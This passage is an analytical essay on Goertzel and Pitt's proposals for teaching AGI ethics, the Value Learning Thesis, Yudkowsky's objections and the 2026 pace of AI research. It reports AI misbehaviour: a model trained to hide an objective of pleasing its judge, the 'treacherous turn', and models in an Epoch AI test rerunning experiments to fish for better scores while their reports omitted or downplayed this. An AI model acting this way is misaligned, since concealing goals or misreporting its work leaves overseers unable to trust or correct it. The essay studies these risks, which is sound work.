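Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory, such as memory for events and memory for skills. In a talk at Yale, Goertzel linked each kind to a kind of ethical knowledge, and he called this the talk's most innovative point in *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy (from my Yale talk...)* (2009). The 2012 paper also matches each kind of memory with a way for agents to communicate, and recommends using all of these forms of communication to teach ethics.

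| Memory | Ethical knowledge | Matching way of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Dramatic: evoking a real or imagined scene |
| Sensorimotor (sensations and movements) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | Depictive: making a picture or sound that gives the learner a similar experience |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoned moral judgement | Linguistic: explaining in words |
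| Procedural (skills) | Ethical habit, even where the reasons are unclear | Demonstrative: doing something for the learner to imitate |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Paying attention to ethical considerations at the right time | Indicative: pointing something out |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when ends justify means | Intentional: telling the learner what one is trying to do |

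Goertzel and Pitt argue that an ethically mature mind balances all six. For example, someone who can recite every rule about kindness but never notices that a colleague is upset will seldom apply those rules.

Goertzel and Pitt also describe where OpenCog would store each kind of knowledge. Facts and principles go into the AtomSpace, a network of weighted connections, and the system reasons about them with probabilistic logic. Patterns of attention build up as the system uses its knowledge, and they fade slowly. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that this slowness would help a system with a good early education resist unethical replacements for what it had learned.

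Their advice to teachers would also apply to teaching people. Teachers should visibly follow their own principles, because otherwise what the system is told will conflict with what it remembers seeing. If the system notices an inconsistency, it should ask about it, since the teacher may have been following a subtler principle than the stated one. Lessons should concern situations the system actually encounters. It should practise on thought experiments about other minds as well as real decisions, and teachers should explain their praise and criticism.

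### Four stages of ethical development

The teaching also has to suit the learner's stage of development. Goertzel and Bugaj presented a theory of such stages in 2008 at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. They drew on two psychologists with very different accounts of moral growth. Lawrence Kohlberg emphasised logical judgement about justice, and Carol Gilligan emphasised empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj thought nobody gets past childish ethics without integrating the two.

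At the pre-ethical stage, a mind shows empathy only erratically and has no consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings. At the conventional stage, it understands the common sense of the Golden Rule, has some notion of fairness, and compares its behavior with others'. Its empathy is steadier but works best for those similar to it. It understands law and order, though it may respond with systematic disobedience.

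A mind at the mature stage tries to organize its principles into a coherent system. It uses reason to extend empathy to people whose experience is unlike its own, and to decide when not to act on empathy. At the enlightened stage, it gives up the illusion of moral certainty, becomes humble about its ethical intuitions, and feels compassion for all sentient beings. It watches itself for backsliding because it knows it can't operate at this level all the time.

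In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt amended the theory so that maturity requires integrating the ethics of all six kinds of memory, including logic and empathy. They argue that the order of lessons matters. For example, an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers will get little from an abstract account of justice, because it has no experience to connect the words to.

Goertzel and Pitt also want the system to have stable top goals, which fits awkwardly with the enlightened stage. An enlightened mind is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs and takes an "adaptive, insightful approach to civil disobedience", so a system that had completed this education might decide that its top goals were mistaken. That is an uncomfortable quality in a machine that is still being tested, even if people may want it in a moral adult.

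Cox instead objects to mainstream ethical theories in general. He thinks they suit AGI badly because they seek universal, absolute principles, like the Golden Rule, that a single reasoner could apply alone. He prefers an ethics based on dialogue. Goertzel and Bugaj's stages partly meet his objection, since the last one replaces certainty with case-by-case judgement, but a mind developing through them still does most of its reasoning by itself.

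The order of the stages follows the development of human children, who learn to share toys before they can read philosophy. A language model can learn about both in the same training run. It's an open question whether learning ethics without that order puts a machine at a disadvantage.

### A game character learns to share

Goertzel and Pitt were using OpenCog to control characters in a video-game world, where they intended human players to act as teachers. One of these characters might have six planks and need three, while another player, Ana, needs three more to finish a bridge.

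When Ana makes her figure slump, the character's perceptual system activates its representation of sadness and brings it to the centre of attention. The character may later recognise the same state in players it has never met. The teacher points at the half-built bridge, so the character learns that a person standing idle beside unfinished work deserves attention. Then the teacher gives Ana a plank, and the character copies the action.

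So far, the character might have learned only to move planks from one player to another, so the teacher says the aim is to help Ana finish her bridge. The character stores the whole episode, including the teacher's praise, and can recall it when somebody else runs out of rope. Finally, the teacher explains that it's good to share what you don't need with someone who does. After several such episodes, the character might also work out that rule for itself.

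A later request could be harder, such as a player asking for planks to wall somebody in. The rule about sharing and the memory of Ana both favour handing them over, but the character also knows what the planks are for and can imagine how the trapped player would feel. Having several kinds of ethical knowledge helps here because one can correct another.

However, the lesson doesn't show the teacher why the character shares. Goertzel and Pitt would initially bias the system's goals towards seeking the teacher's approval, and a character that shares because the teacher likes it will behave the same in every lesson the teacher attends as one that shares because Ana needs planks. The teacher can tell them apart only by finding out what the character does when it believes nobody is watching, and a clever enough character may suspect a test.

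### A human education without human motives

Goertzel and Pitt want an AGI to learn ethics much as people do, but they advise against giving it human-like motivation. These recommendations are in tension because sensorimotor ethics depends on mirroring other people's feelings, and Goertzel and Pitt trace human empathy to bodily experiences that a robot or game character never has.

Besides finding human motives unreliable, Goertzel and Pitt argued that developers could not yet choose to build a truly human-like mind. If engineers could build a detailed digital human with a closely human-like body, they could understand its ethics by analogy with ordinary people and treat its troubles with psychology and psychiatry. They could even give it false memories of a family, though Goertzel and Pitt admitted this would be ethically questionable. But the two thought such a project infeasible in the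 near future, so they saw the choice as one between different kinds of non-human mind. They also doubted that a person able to outwit everyone else would keep behaving well without a social contract to constrain them.

The compromise is reasonable as engineering. People teach the system its values, and an engineered goal system motivates it to act on them. But if the connection between the two is faulty, even a system with a perfect moral education could know what kindness requires and have no particular reason to do it.

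### The value learning thesis

Goertzel later tried to explain why a good upbringing should produce real values. IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published his 2015 essay on the subject, which proposes two theses. The Value Learning Thesis applies to a system that meets three conditions:

1. Its general intelligence rises over time from below human level to human level.
2. People teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, in real interactions as well as in the abstract.
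3. It generally has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to carry out its teachers' requests.

According to the thesis, such a system will very likely "actually manifest human values" once it reaches human level. Goertzel means that it will act, and judge other people's actions, broadly in line with those values. He notes that the thesis also holds for human children.

He thinks a system with limited resources will find it much easier to hold human values than to fake them, because those values form a complicated web of beliefs and judgements. Lies quickly become hard to keep up, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely. He also appeals to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. He suggests that the brain saves effort by simulating other people with the same machinery it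 uses to run itself, and that this works better when the two people share values.

Yudkowsky had often argued that a random mind would not share human values because they are so complex. Goertzel uses the same complexity to argue that a taught mind would share them. His argument is ingenious, but it considers only two possibilities, that the system holds the values or that it fakes them. A system might instead learn to do whatever its teachers reward, without lying to anyone or keeping a secret plan. That rule is far simpler than the whole of human ethics and gives the right answer in nearly every lesson, and it becomes a more attractive shortcut the more complex human values are.

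Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, and the result suggests how a system could pretend to have human-like values. The model had learned to please its judge, and it kept doing so in new situations while concealing what it was doing. The researchers created both tendencies deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces them. But it is evidence against the idea that pretence is too demanding for a real system.

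The condition about spare computing power is also hard to rely on. Developers want their systems to do more than the minimum, and they have strong commercial reasons to provide the computing power. Goertzel conceded that the thesis might hold better for some designs than for others, and he wanted researchers to find out which. He set aside many of the known problems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards, because he thought pure reinforcement learners would never be efficient enough to learn human values. Today's language models are not pure reinforcement learners, but their developers do use rewards to shape their behaviour, so those problems are relevant again.

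### What OpenCog might learn from its teachers

About a month after proposing the thesis, Goertzel applied it to his own design. *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015) starts with eight provisional top goals, including joy, growth, choice, self-preservation and human fulfilment. Programmers would state most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. The goals would be starting points, and the system would learn what they meant through many kinds of joint activity with people.

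Goertzel recognized that this could go wrong because a system can't calculate human fulfilment exactly and will pursue approximations instead. With a bad approximation, the system might conclude that people are fulfilled when they aren't, and that it has nothing to gain by improving the approximation. He thought the flexibility that allows such errors is the same flexibility that would let the system absorb human values.

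Even if all went well, he didn't expect OpenCog to copy its teachers' values exactly. It reasons with probabilities, so he thought it would drop many human inconsistencies. For example, people care much more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world, and he expected OpenCog to show much less of this bias. He also expected it to be less tribal, and to favor modern culture over older values where they conflict. He concluded that the example supports only "a limited version" of the Value Learning Thesis.

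Goertzel counts some things as inconsistency that other people call loyalty. A parent who puts their own child before a stranger's isn't obviously making a mistake, and many people would not want a powerful machine to correct this preference. Goertzel admitted that people who prefer the older values would be less happy with the result, and that the goals closely matched his own. In his 2002 essay on AGI ethics, he likewise explained that by a "positive" force he meant one "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system". The method could presumably pass on other teachers' values too, including bad ones.

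### Yudkowsky's detached lever

Yudkowsky had attacked the idea of raising an AI like a child in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction story he had heard second-hand. A captain exploring a captured alien ship that can pass through asteroids prises off the lever that controls this ability and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was attached to.

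In Yudkowsky's view, loving parents help to produce kind children because natural selection has given children complex machinery that responds to kind treatment. People overlook this machinery because it is always there, while upbringing varies and is easy to see.

He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic complexity than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and connect that signal to its fur. Similarly, he argues, a mind that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly is harder to design than one that is kind regardless, so a programmer who can't build the simpler mind can't build the more complicated one. A system that only wants to maximise the number of paperclips will still want that after a loving upbringing.

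Learners also do more than copy what they are given. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages turn it into a creole, a new language with a full grammar. Soviet schools failed to turn children into selfless workers because no known upbringing has that effect on people. An AGI with different machinery might fill the gaps in its moral lessons in ways that no teacher had imagined.

Goertzel thought an OpenCog system would become loving if people taught it to be. He said this intuition came from understanding OpenCog's architecture, which he knew to be very different from a human mind, and not from mistaking machines for children. Under the first of the nine measures, developers would build the machinery before anyone starts teaching, which fits this answer.

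But most of the machinery in the 2012 paper is for storing and using ethical knowledge, and a system can store memories of other people's distress without caring about it. In OpenCog, the reason to care had to come from the goal system, and the paper's main suggestion for the early stages was a desire for the teacher's approval. Yudkowsky's objection therefore considerably weakens the proposal, though he never claimed that a machine could not have the right machinery. He thought that designing it was the real problem, and that talk of "learning" made the problem sound easier than it was.

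He also mocked AI programs that stored statements such as "apple is a fruit", because a word in a database has no meaning behind it. This part of his essay has aged less well. Language models have since learned a great deal about what words mean, mostly by predicting text, without a human brain or childhood. This shows that a machine can acquire human concepts by a very different route, though not that it will acquire human concern in the same way.

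### Muehlhauser's objections

In the first part of their dialogue, Muehlhauser pressed Goertzel on a related weakness. Goertzel had recommended reasoning carefully while also listening to one's heart and intuition. Muehlhauser thought this was too vague, and suggested asking how anyone would program it into an AI as one way to get a more precise answer. Goertzel replied that he didn't plan to program such lessons, and that people would mostly teach them to OpenCog through shared experience. That is a fair answer about the lessons, but somebody still has to program the system that learns them, which Yudkowsky had said was the hard part.

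Goertzel and Muehlhauser's argument about whether a capable system would keep a foolish goal also began here, with the example of a brilliant machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", a phrase Muehlhauser said he couldn't understand.

When pressed to explain, Goertzel gave a more concrete argument. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems may have to rely partly on implicit processes that interact with their surroundings. These processes could make a system drift from some goals towards others. He suspected that a system free to revise its goals based on experience would be very unlikely to settle on Mickey Mouse. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that Muehlhauser had no rigorous argument that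 such a machine was possible.

If Goertzel is right about drift, an AGI's good goals could change too, so people would have to stay closely involved in raising it for as long as it kept learning. He wanted that anyway, but it is a much larger commitment than a few years of patient teaching.

One commenter on the dialogue suggested that Yudkowsky's followers pictured an AGI as essentially a computer program, while Goertzel pictured something roughly half program and half person. This difference explains a lot of the disagreement. Today's language models look more like Goertzel's picture than Muehlhauser's, at least in conversation, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. It is much less clear whether their motivations resemble those of people.

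### Knowing ethics and caring about it

People can have moral knowledge without the motivation to act on it. A successful con artist, for example, understands trust very well. An AGI might also have the knowledge without the motivation. Goertzel and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on Hyperon that language models predict people's moral judgements well. This is encouraging for the first of the nine measures, which concerns the capacity to acquire ethical knowledge, but it is only weak evidence about what a model will do when it could gain by ignoring that knowledge.

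The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a capable AI's behaviour can't stray very far from its understanding of what people mean. Goertzel took the idea for his theses partly from Loosemore, and the IEET essay reproduces an exchange on the subject between Loosemore and Kaj Sotala. In a common scenario, people tell an AI to maximise human happiness and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, although it knows they didn't mean that. Loosemore replied that an AI with so little regard for what people mean would have shown it long before, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. He argued that a machine that got its instructions wrong in this way could never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

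This works well against an AI that misunderstands instructions or carries them out badly, but less well against one that understands them and has its own reasons to comply for now. Such an AI would stack the blocks correctly every time. Bostrom calls the danger a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel accepted that nobody can rule this out but saw no reason to think it especially likely. An AI that absorbs values from its dealings with people "could still learn the wrong lessons", he wrote. He proposed experiments on systems below human level to find out when agents turn on their makers and whether the quality of their relationship makes a difference. This is a good proposal because it would test the claim that the case for a caring upbringing depends on.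 A useful experiment would give similar systems different upbringings and compare them in situations their lessons hadn't covered, including some where behaving well meant losing a reward.

The OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is a small example of how an AI's conduct can differ from its instructions. Goertzel and Pitt would probably say that it had a written rule against being unpleasant but lacked the other five kinds of ethical knowledge.

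Teaching that does take hold may still not last, since later fine-tuning can damage a model's values.

### The value evolution thesis

Goertzel's second thesis, which he called the Value Evolution Thesis, concerns what happens after an AGI has learned human values and begins to improve itself. The thesis assumes that the AGI holds a human value system that accepts substrate independence, the idea that what matters about a mind is its pattern of organisation and not the material it runs on. It also assumes that the AGI improves itself in a "relatively conservative" way, studying each change beforehand and reversing those that turn out to be obviously bad.

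The thesis compares this AGI with a population of humans who hold roughly the same values and upgrade their own brains with similar care. Neither has a single predictable future, so Goertzel compares the probabilities of the different kinds of mind that each might become:

P(future minds | careful AGI) ≈ P(future minds | careful humans)

He reasons that the AGI and the humans will probably change themselves in the same ways because they have the same values and regard themselves as basically the same sort of being. The journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, describes both theses as "semi-formalized".

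Human values might not survive under this thesis. Goertzel expects careful self-improvement to produce values radically different from today's, whether humans or machines do the improving. Each version of a mind may find the next one acceptable, even if the first would find the last outrageous. He compares this to the difference between cavemen and modern people, and says it doesn't worry him. He calls the outcome "an unusual kind of 'human-friendliness'", and thinks it is the only kind people can sensibly ask for. Someone who wants an AGI to protect people alive today might reasonably find this inadequate.

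Goertzel names two things that could make the thesis false. Substrate independence might be wrong, in which case brains and computers would probably develop differently whatever their owners believed. Tiny initial differences between the AGI and the humans might also grow until their descendants had nothing in common. He answers this second possibility by arguing that small differences between humans would then grow too, so both sets of possible futures would be very spread out and the thesis could still hold.

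Two distributions can both be widely spread without overlapping. The thesis requires the AGI's values and human values to spread over the same range, and Goertzel supports this only with his intuition that the difference between the AGI and humans matters no more than the differences among people.

His two examples of careful self-improvement also differ in who checks for and reverses bad changes, though he doesn't discuss this. The human gives close friends the power to reverse any change that seems to go radically against their shared values, while the AGI studies its own changes and installs its own means of reversing them. If the human goes wrong, the friends can still judge the change with values it hasn't affected, but the AGI may have to use its faulty values to detect the fault in them.

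## Slow self-improvement, ethics research in step, and an early start

Goertzel and Pitt want people and other AGIs to take part whenever an AGI changes itself, so that it is less likely to go off course unnoticed, even if this slows it down. They also want researchers to revise their ethical theories at each new level of capability, and developers to start serious work on AGI early, while computers and programming tools are still poor enough to keep progress gradual. Together, these measures imply that people can keep correcting an AGI only while it develops slowly enough for them to follow.

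### Self-modification in company

In 2012 nobody had seen a program make itself steadily more intelligent, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could predict much about how this would happen. Besides rewriting its own code, an AGI might take over more machines, or design better ones and have somebody build them. They considered the usual comparison with a nuclear chain reaction "more poetic than scientific", because self-improvement could hit unforeseen bottlenecks or accelerate in unforeseen ways.

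Goertzel and Pitt advise keeping an AGI from modifying itself in isolation, which they think is possible only if it has a strong built-in motive to consult others. For example, a system that finds a faster way to search its memory might explain the change to its developers and to other AGIs, predict the effects, and wait for a reaction before installing it. Goertzel and Pitt don't describe a procedure in this detail, but they accept that the system would improve more slowly than it could alone.

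A system that consults people about every change will also consult them before weakening its motive to do so, which gives them a chance to object. But the reviewers must understand the proposals and have time for them. A team that needs a day for each proposal can handle five a week. If the system starts making five hundred a week, the team must hire many more people, approve most proposals without careful review, or make the system wait while less careful projects overtake it. The reviewers also depend on the system to describe its changes honestly.

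Goertzel still favours this approach. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he reports that his team's OmegaClaw agents improve their own code and architecture through reflection and interactions with their "human friends". He doesn't claim to know how fast a takeoff would be. He expects Hyperon to improve in small steps, by proposing and testing programs that people can read, and concludes that "Legible takeoff is safer takeoff, whatever its speed." The phrase "whatever its speed" goes too far, because a readable record protects people only if they have time to read it.

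### Revising the ethics at each stage

Goertzel and Pitt expected progress to force researchers to revise many ideas about AGI and ethics, including their own. Ideally, researchers would re-examine those ideas at each level of intelligence, using data from the systems available at that point, and change the designs before going further. For example, a theory might predict that a game character taught to share will still share when its teacher is absent. Researchers could test this on the character and correct the theory before anyone relied on it for a system running a city's power supply.

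This is a sensible way to learn, but evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, a weak system may behave the same whether or not anyone is watching because it can't tell the difference. The method therefore works best with many small stages, so that researchers never have to apply a theory far beyond the systems they tested it on.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system with at least human-level intelligence that would police the world and forcibly prevent anyone from creating more advanced AGI too early. It would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. They thought this could work in principle, but they didn't know how the system could come to power ethically, and they worried that it might behave unpredictably. Building it might also require much the same technology as the AGI it was supposed to delay.

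### How an early start could keep progress slow

Goertzel and Pitt's more practical suggestion is to slow AGI development down by beginning it sooner, which they acknowledge is somewhat ironic. The argument needs five premises:

1. If AGI is possible, somebody will build it, because governments won't prevent it.
2. Computers, programming languages and algorithms will keep improving, whether or not anyone works on AGI.
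3. The same ideas about AGI take longer to turn into working systems with poor tools than with good ones.
4. Ethical theory doesn't speed up as much when tools improve, so ethicists can keep pace more easily while the tools are poor.
5. Developers who start early will get through the dangerous stages before the tools become fast.

Goertzel and Pitt state their premises about governments and tools. They leave two others unstated, that ethicists can use the time and that the dangerous stages come early, but an early start makes AGI safer only if both are true. They also feared that if serious work waited, "parties relatively unconcerned with ethics" could rush ahead by brute force once they had enough computing power.

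An example with invented numbers shows the argument in its strongest form. Suppose a project can afford 1 unit of computing power in year 0, and this amount doubles every two years. A good AGI design needs 32 units to match a clever animal, 1,024 to match a human, and 32,768 to go far beyond one. The project can afford those amounts in years 10, 20 and 30. The table shows the year in which each level arrives, depending on when developers finish the design.

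| Design finished | Animal level | Human level | Far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| Year 30 | Year 30 | Year 30 | Year 30 |

If the developers finish in year 0, hardware limits their progress, and ethicists get ten years with animal-level systems and another ten with human-level ones. If the developers finish in year 30, they can already afford enough computing power for every level, so the system could pass through all three as fast as they could switch on more machines. AI researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang.

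The same table also shows a disadvantage of starting early, since human-level AGI arrives in year 20 instead of year 30. Ethicists would have ten years of pure theory and ten years with animal-level systems before it arrives, whereas the latest start would give them thirty years of pure theory. Whether the early start is better depends on how much ethicists can learn from real systems that they can't learn from theory. Goertzel and Pitt thought this would be a great deal, and the experiments on hidden objectives in language models suggest that the two were right.

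A more serious weakness is the assumption that progress in AGI doesn't affect how fast hardware improves. An animal-level system would be worth a lot of money, so investors would pay for bigger machines. Suppose affordable computing power doubles every year after year 10. Human level then arrives in year 15 and the level far beyond it in year 20, so the early start has brought both later stages forward and halved the time between them. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting results to attract money to AGI and hoped some of it would go to AGI ethics, but they didn't consider how the rest would affect the timetable.

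In an early LessWrong discussion of the paper, *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, one participant doubted that the approach would work if there was a hard takeoff or a serious hardware overhang, but thought it might if the takeoff came some time after the first AGI systems. Goertzel and Pitt could partly agree, because an early start is meant to prevent an overhang. But starting early can't help if the overhang already exists, and in 2012 nobody knew how much computing power an AGI would need.

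Another comment in the discussion called the case for starting early "a little shaky" and pointed out that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the advice. Goertzel and Pitt were open about this, and said the argument was why they were working on OpenCog. Their interest is a reason to look harder at the premises they left unstated, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. People trying to build an AGI have little incentive to ask whether their success would speed up everyone else.

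The early start didn't really happen in the way Goertzel and Pitt hoped. OpenCog remained far from AGI while computers kept improving. Companies built today's strongest models by training very large neural networks with enormous computing power, which looks a lot like the brute force that Goertzel and Pitt had warned about. Their warning was less accurate about the people involved, since several of those companies take safety seriously.

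### Would governments hold AGI back?

The case for building AGI sooner is much weaker if governments can slow everyone down. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments wouldn't do this, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment" that would make human-level AGI look close. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious candidate for that moment.

They relied mostly on how valuable ordinary AI already was. They found it hard to imagine the US government making people give up Google for a 1997 search engine, Wall Street abandoning its trading programs, or officials setting an IQ limit for video-game characters. The one partial counterexample they knew of was nuclear power, where policy had slowed research, but nuclear power is clearly defined, poses immediate risks, and affects a single industry. They also allowed that an international ban might become possible if the Sputnik moment proved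 an illusion and progress stalled, because diplomats would then have time to negotiate.

One LessWrong participant suggested that the nearest precedent in computing was the US government's restrictions on cryptography. Those restrictions proved infeasible, and the government abandoned them. The comparison favours Goertzel and Pitt, because cryptography, like open-source AGI, is software that anybody can copy.

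In June 2026, the US government did restrain advanced AI, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

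Goertzel and Pitt predicted that no government would explicitly ban AGI, and making two models unavailable for nineteen days falls far short of a ban. But they also called it "remote and absurd" that a government would restrain the AI of their own day, because AI was too valuable. By 2026 AI was far more valuable, and the government restrained it anyway. Goertzel and Pitt also expected officials to struggle to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The Commerce Department could avoid much of that problem by acting against two specific products from one company.

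That method works because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can switch off access. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Goertzel and Pitt's forecast therefore holds up best for open projects like their own. The premise that somebody will build AGI regardless is weaker than they thought but not refuted.

Goertzel remains sceptical of attempts to slow AI down. In his 2026 essay, he criticises Anthropic's proposal to preserve the option of a pause. Under the proposal, laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic conceded that comparable arms-control agreements took decades and that "we don't have that long". Goertzel adds that inspectors could verify a pause only if AGI needs huge, easily visible computing centres, and he is designing Hyperon to run on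 ordinary machines.

If he succeeds, though, his 2012 argument for starting early no longer applies. An AGI that could run on ordinary machines would now have an enormous number of them available, a large hardware overhang like the one in the last row of the table.

### AI systems that do AI research

Most self-improvement in 2026 consists of AI models writing code and running experiments for the companies that train their successors, rather than one program rewriting its own source code. People remain involved, as Goertzel and Pitt wanted, but mainly because the companies still employ them, not because the models have a built-in motive to consult anyone.

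One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. METR, which evaluates AI models, originally found that time horizons doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

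Models do worse at research that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This is probably because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

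Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a direct test of whether a model can invent a training method. Their organisation, Epoch AI, chose a recent method devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen this method, each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

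Neither came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slow training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human method did better but still didn't fully match it. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But it is good evidence that in October 2026 AI still needed human researchers.

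Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to discuss its changes with people, but the test also showed that a model's reports can mislead them. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Anyone who relied on these reports would have approved methods that did little or nothing, so reviewers have to check the work itself, which takes much more time.

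AI can speed up human researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access to its internal data and concluded that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

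Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers to produce such an effect. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall. She then assumes that researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally:

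rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

With C unchanged, L must rise fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. Cotra settles on a tenfold increase, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Neither figure is precise, because the formula is very simple and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

It is still unclear whether a hard takeoff is coming. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop this acceleration. Even without it, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that people could cope.

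Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical about how far AI has progressed. He compared extrapolations from METR's time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on models' work inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much harder than benchmarks, people have more time than the steepest forecasts suggest.

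AI has not had a hard takeoff, since people have been able to study and argue about each generation of models. But Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages to be slow, and they have not been. A philosophy journal can easily take a year to publish a paper. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as METR originally found, it doubles three times in that year.

### Whether ethics has kept step

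In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt complained that funders and researchers paid little attention to AGI ethics. That is no longer true, and companies now tie some of their safety rules to levels of capability, much as Goertzel and Pitt recommended. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as at least a doubling of the earlier pace. In its filing for a public share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

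The people who monitor the pace of AI research have had trouble keeping up with it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated AI research and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusions. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's own investigation found such a speed-up only six months later. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected it either, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an increase of only 15 to 30 per cent for the year.

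AI can speed up safety research too. Anthropic had nine AI agents study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, working in parallel and each with a different research direction. This is a small version of the problem people will face in supervising systems more intelligent than themselves. The experiment suits AI agents because a computer can score the results.

Much of ethics isn't like that. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Goertzel and Pitt's assumption that better tools speed up ethical theory less than they speed up AGI seems right so far. This makes their advice to advance the two together more important but harder to follow, because the gap will widen unless developers slow down or many more people work on ethics.

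Those people would also need to see the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. An open-source project would have published that evidence for ethicists to study, but its competitors could also have used it to go faster.

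## Agreeing on the values to build in

Readable goals, careful teaching and slow self-improvement are ways to give an AGI the values its developers intend, but somebody still has to choose those values. The founders of an open project can't do it alone, because they depend on volunteers to write and check the code, and anyone who dislikes the goals can fork the project and change them. The founders also have no special right to decide for everyone their system might affect. Yudkowsky agreed with Goertzel and Pitt on this last point. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

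The sixth of the nine measures is to help people with opposed views reach a real consensus, which could then shape the system's top goals. This requires knowing what would count as a consensus, a question Yudkowsky and Goertzel answered differently.

### Extrapolating, aggregating and blending

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

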